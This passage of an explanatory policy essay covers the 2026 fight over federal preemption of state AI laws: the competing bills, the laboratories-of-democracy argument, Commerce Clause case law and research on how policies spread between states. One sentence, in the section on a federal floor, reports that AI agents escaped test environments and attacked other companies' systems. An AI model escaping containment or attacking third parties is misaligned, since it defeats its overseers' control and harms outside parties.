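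Minnesota could therefore enforce its law for two months. The appeals court's order does not show whether the judges doubted the law itself or only thought that xAI should not have to comply during the appeal. A final victory for xAI on free-speech grounds would do little for the administration's preemption campaign, because it would rest on the First Amendment rather than on federal AI policy, and the same amendment would restrict Congress if it tried to pass a similar nationwide ban.

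### Federal rules in exchange for preemption

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the legislative framework that Trump had requested. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a more detailed trade on June 4. Their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It would have left alone state laws on how people use or deploy AI, including Colorado's duties for employers and landlords. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, among the laws it would block, a summary from Trahan's office listed a California law requiring developers to publish summaries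 of their training data and part of another on marking AI-generated content.

According to the summary, the draft would also "federalize" the frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois. Much of what those states require would have become federal law. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and the draft defined a catastrophe in nearly the same way as California. Breaking the draft's safety requirements could have led to penalties of up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general would have kept a role in enforcement. The draft also had provisions on incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification organizations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

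This ban was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium, and it came with federal rules. Industry, civil-society and labor groups still opposed it, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) recounts. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation, objected that the draft would turn the existing state rules into a federal ceiling. States could not have regulated model development to address a new danger that appeared during the three years. His group ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state.

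Obernolte and Trahan later introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill would preserve generally applicable laws, protections for minors, and rules for companies and people who use AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by September 17, but none had reached the floor.

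### The move toward a federal floor

Over the summer, AI agents escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' systems. In a September 16 letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies cited those incidents and asked for binding federal safety standards and a federal floor. They warned senators not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

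Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act of November 19 uses what she calls "floor preemption," which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal rules and override weaker ones. Deciding which laws are stronger may be difficult, because a state could, for instance, set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than Congress does but require a less thorough audit.

Two more proposals followed in early December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that neither these proposals nor Trahan's revised bill would preempt stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and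 let the government block dangerous ones.

The bills differ in how much they would require of developers. Trahan's sets no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues describe as formalizing the Trump administration's current approach. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how quickly models' capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, so state laws might be the only binding rules on some subjects until then.

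At a panel in Washington on December 1, Fiefia criticized a three-year preemption provision in what Keith calls the "Frontier AI Act", saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He was probably referring to the earlier Obernolte–Trahan proposal, because their June draft contained a three-year ban, while Trahan's November revision would let stronger state laws stand.

### After the midterms

Democrats will control the House from January 2027, after the November midterm elections, and Broadband Breakfast expects the debate there to center on Trahan's revised bill. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will expire and have to be reintroduced. Trahan has said she is still talking to Obernolte, but he has not formally joined the revision. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three proposals with a Republican backer.

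In November the National Governors Association called for a federal framework to address national AI risks, with states protecting consumers, workers and children, according to *'Humans must stay in control'* (Stanciuc, 2026). A House majority would need the Senate's agreement to enact that division, and if Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. His Justice Department can keep challenging state laws in court whether or not Congress passes anything.

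## Does the laboratory saying support leaving AI to the states?

At the Washington panel on December 1, 2026, Utah Representative Doug Fiefia defended state AI laws by saying, "These are laboratories of democracy." According to Keith, he argued that states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. He would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and let states keep authority over subjects such as children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud.

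Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, use the saying more broadly. They argue that states can act faster than Congress, know their residents' concerns better, and can compare approaches that might "inform eventual and better federal policy". Some conservatives use the phrase too. A Fox News op-ed calls the states' laboratories key to America's AI future, but proposes that Congress set narrow limits on bills modeled on California's and Colorado's.

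Advocates of a national rule mostly accept that states may experiment, but deny that the effects of state AI laws stay within the state. Neil Chilson says in Nicastro (2025), *Strangling AI, One State at a Time*, that "once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment." Thierer (2025) said in his testimony for the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads* that the laboratory ideal fails when one or two large states in effect set the standard for everyone.

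### Do the effects stay within the state?

Developers train a frontier model and then sell it everywhere. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* that a state rule affecting training therefore affects people who can't vote in that state. Thierer cites a related point that the law professor Dan Burk made about the internet in 1997. If online companies follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, a state can't try lighter regulation, because its residents get the same product as everyone else, and the country has no second policy to compare with the first.

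How far this applies depends on what a law requires. A limit on training data would affect every user of the model. But developers can meet the disclosure duties in California's SB 53 without changing the model, and people in Ohio can read their safety frameworks for free. Companies can also use filters or added instructions to change much of a model's behavior after training, and could apply some of those changes only in certain states. In the R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States*, Frazier and Thierer concede that some state rules might not alter the AI available elsewhere, though they think it is hard to tell those rules from the ones that would.

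A law that doesn't regulate the AI model itself can still add to a patchwork of state rules. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) describes the complaint of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, that companies face different definitions, duties and enforcement standards from state to state. At the December panel, the association's president, Matt Schruers, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Conflicting requirements like these are a more serious problem than filling in several similar forms.

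Sanders and Schneier reply that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs already cope with local regulation, and that AI companies comply with stricter rules in the European Union. The European comparison is a good one for large companies. The comparison with food and drugs is weaker because, as Thierer points out, Congress has preempted some state rules on food and drug safety. Schruers also worries that small businesses might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. This objection is stronger against Colorado's rules on automated decisions, which also cover small companies, than against the frontier laws, which put their heaviest duties on the largest developers.

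Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the trade group's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity, so it can't show whether those laws are slowing adoption.

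A state's failure to regulate can also harm people in other states. If someone uses a model built in a lightly regulated state to attack a hospital elsewhere, that hospital's patients suffer. In *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, Frazier (2025) himself warns that AI has made it easier to create bioweapons. He concludes that only the federal government should regulate frontier models, even if Congress has not acted. His example is a good argument for a federal safety rule but a poor argument for having no rule at all.

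In *Living Under Someone Else's Law*, Gerken and Dawson regard spillovers as a normal part of democracy. One of their examples is a Vermont law that required labels on genetically modified food sold in the state, wherever the producer was based. The law's effects outside Vermont gave Congress a reason to take up a question it had left alone, and in 2016 Congress replaced the law with a national labeling requirement.

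### The pork case

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred that this power also limits state laws, even where Congress has not legislated, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. A state may not favor its own businesses over out-of-state competitors. It also may not directly control sales in other states, as New York tried to do in the 1930s by dictating what its milk dealers paid farmers in Vermont. Courts can also strike down an evenhanded law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

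In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court considered a California law that bans the sale of pork from breeding pigs confined too tightly to turn around, or from their offspring. The law applies wherever the farm is, and California imports nearly all its pork, so farmers in other states bore most of the cost of compliance. The producers argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business outside its borders. They did not accuse California of favoring its own farmers.

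All nine justices rejected an automatic ban on laws with such effects. The Court also rejected, by five votes to four, the producers' argument that the burdens outweighed the benefits. But the five justices in the majority disagreed about why, and six justices were willing to keep weighing burdens against benefits in later cases. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz acknowledges in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that the Court has narrowed the doctrine, but argues that some state AI proposals would fail that test.

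Frazier told Congress that AI differs from pork because "a pig is a pig", while a model trained under one state's rules will differ from one trained under another's. A farmer can raise some pigs for California and others for everyone else, but a developer can't afford fifty training runs. This distinction could matter if a state tried to dictate how developers train models, but it matters much less for a law on publishing safety plans or explaining a rejected rental application, since neither requires a second training run. Frazier also admits that the constitutional basis for barring states from regulating beyond their borders is unsettled. xAI included a Commerce Clause claim in its suit against Colorado, but no judge has ruled on it.

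Congress can preempt state AI laws even if they all survive such challenges. *Ross* decided what California could do when Congress had not acted, not whether Congress should act.

### Rules on development and rules on use

Frazier and Fiefia disagree about preemption, but both would divide AI regulation between Congress and the states much as the National Governors Association proposed. Frazier would leave the development of frontier models to Congress and let states regulate how people use AI within their borders. Thierer would leave less to the states. He would have Congress preempt state requirements for bias audits and impact assessments, and let states punish discrimination under general laws after it happens.

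The laboratory saying fits rules on the local use of AI better than rules on its development. If Colorado requires landlords to explain how a scoring tool contributed to a rejection, applicants in Colorado get the explanation and landlords there do most of the work of complying. Kansas legislators can watch the results without anything changing in their state. But the tool's developer, which also has duties under the law, may be in Texas. A ban on fake nudes also concerns use, but it may force a company to redesign its product. When a rule affects both use and development, Congress could ask whether a company can comply in one state without changing what it offers in the others. That would be a better guide than whether the statute mentions developers.

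### Do states learn from one another?

Other states learn little from even a well-contained trial unless they pay attention to its results. *States as Policy Laboratories* (Volden, 2006) found evidence that they sometimes do. Volden studied state changes to the Children's Health Insurance Program, which covers children in low-income families, between 1998 and 2001. He paired each state with every other state in each year, then tested whether a state was more likely to move toward another's policy when that policy had succeeded.

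Under the Children's Health Insurance Program, states copied successful policies more often than failing ones. Success mattered most when a change lowered costs and when legislatures rather than agencies made the decision. But Congress had created the program, helped pay for it and given every state the same broad goal, and states could compare how many children had insurance. States have no comparable measure of whether AI safety plans prevent catastrophes or whether disclosure rules reduce discrimination.

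DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, studied 602 policies that states adopted from the 1950s to 2020. For each policy and year, they estimated how likely a state without the policy was to adopt it, and tested whether earlier adoption by similar states predicted adoption. They measured similarity by geography, population and economy, presidential vote, and party control of the state government.

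Their similarity score is zero when similar states have adopted a policy about as often as other states, and approaches one when adoption is heavily concentrated among similar states. In the 1970s, the odds that a state would adopt a policy were about 43 percent higher when the geography score was one rather than zero, compared with 11 percent for voting. By the 2010s the figures were about 52 percent for geography and 62 percent for voting. The figure was about 90 percent for shared party control, among states where one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers. Accounting for voters' policy views and for migration between states hardly changed the influence of party control.

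The 2010s expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, shows how partisanship can slow the spread of a policy. The federal government paid all the costs of covering newly eligible people at first and 90 percent later. Republican-leaning states had more residents who stood to gain, but were slower to join. DellaVigna and Kim also found that, among a smaller group of policies that economists had evaluated, party had become a strong predictor of adoption for both effective and ineffective policies.

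These findings are mostly correlations, and DellaVigna and Kim did not know whether most of the 602 policies worked. States under the same party may also learn from each other. Still, the findings make it risky to treat policy diffusion, the spread of a policy from state to state, as proof of success. Frontier AI laws spread among California, New York and Illinois before any results were known, and all three states had Democratic governments. But three states are too few to establish a pattern, and Fiefia, a Republican, was proposing similar rules in Utah until the White House objected.

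In *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy*, Tyler and Gerken (2021) argue that interest groups, activists and donors do much of the work that the saying credits to states. State legislators often lack the time, money and expertise to invent policies, so national organizations supply the research, draft text and political pressure. They cite an Iowa law on public-sector unions that drew heavily on a proposal from a national conservative group that writes model bills. Such groups want to win wherever they have influence, and may have little interest in finding out whether a law worked in the first state that passed it. Tyler and Gerken want courts to set fair rules for this competition instead of trying to insulate states from Washington.

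Frazier proposes using companies as laboratories. In The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance* (2025), he argues that they can collect more data about a policy and revise it faster than states, which often lack ways to review old rules. He is right about the data, but a company can keep an embarrassing result to itself and may measure the effect on its customers without counting harm to anyone else. His advice to states in his testimony is more useful. He recommends that they require independent evaluations, review laws after they take effect, and include sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it.

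### Why would a state go first?

In *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980), the economist and law professor Susan Rose-Ackerman questioned whether states would experiment as much as the country needs. A state that goes first pays for the trial, and its politicians take the blame if it fails. Each state therefore has a reason to free ride by waiting for other states to run trials and then copying whatever works.

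Suppose a trial costs a state $10 million, brings its own residents $6 million in benefits, and gives each of the other 49 states a lesson worth $1 million. The state would lose $4 million, so it declines, even though the country would gain $45 million ($55 million in benefits minus the $10 million cost). A federal grant of $5 million would make the trial worthwhile for the state without changing the national gain, since the grant only moves money from one government to another.

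Having more states allows more policy experiments, but it also means more governments can wait for others to experiment. *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (Strumpf 2002) shows that how much states experiment also depends on how many different policies there are to try. If there are several, each state may learn more by testing its own than by repeating a neighbor's trial. Gabriel Weinberg's *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* similarly argues that independent governments working in parallel will try ideas for AI policy that a single regulator would miss.

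Politicians can also gain from going first. After signing New York's frontier law, Governor Kathy Hochul boasted that it set the "national standard". If that kind of credit is worth $5 million to the politicians in the example, they will run the trial despite the state's $4 million loss. States have enacted many AI laws, so they seem to have enough reason to legislate.

But politicians can get credit for a law when they sign it, years before anyone knows whether it works. That reward can also lead states to try harmful laws. If each of the other 49 states loses $1 million because of the law instead of learning something worth $1 million, the country loses $53 million, and the politicians still benefit. Free riding therefore better explains why states spend so little on evaluating AI laws than why they would pass too few of them.

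### Floor, ceiling, moratorium or time limit

The laboratory argument gives the least support to a moratorium without federal rules. States could still pass new technology-neutral laws, as Thierer notes in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, so the country might learn how well general rules on fraud and discrimination handle AI. But no state could try an AI-specific rule for comparison.

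Such a moratorium might also face a constitutional challenge. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting but did not ban the betting itself. Jared Riggs explains in the Yale Journal on Regulation that, after *Murphy*, Congress cannot simply forbid states to pass a law. The Court distinguished the airline deregulation statute, which it read as giving companies a right to operate free of certain state rules. Defenders of an AI moratorium would have to show that it gives companies a similar right.

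A federal ceiling makes the most sense for rules that force a developer to change a model everywhere. It would give companies one standard and keep a single large state from setting the rule for the country. But states could not then respond to new dangers, an objection Brad Carson of ARI made to the June draft. Alan Butler of EPIC suggested at the December panel that Congress match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts between federal and state law. If Congress did that, it would have less need to block stricter state laws, because fewer states would see a reason to pass them.

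A federal floor suits risks that cross state lines when Congress is unsure how strict to be. Weinberg favors one for existential safety, national security and cross-border harms, with states free to add requirements. States could still try stricter rules, but they couldn't test rules lighter than the federal minimum, which is a version of Burk's objection. Companies would also still face different state rules above the floor. The case for letting states differ is stronger for local uses such as hiring and housing, and Congress could help by funding evaluations that use the same measures in every state.

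Congress could put a time limit on either a ceiling or a moratorium. In R Street Institute's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be 'reckless'*, Thierer offers as a model the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. But Congress kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016, so a deadline doesn't guarantee that states will get their authority back. A time limit would be more useful if Congress also paid for studies during the pause and let state authority return automatically. Sunset clauses in state laws would also force legislators to look at the evidence, without stopping the state experiments that produce it.
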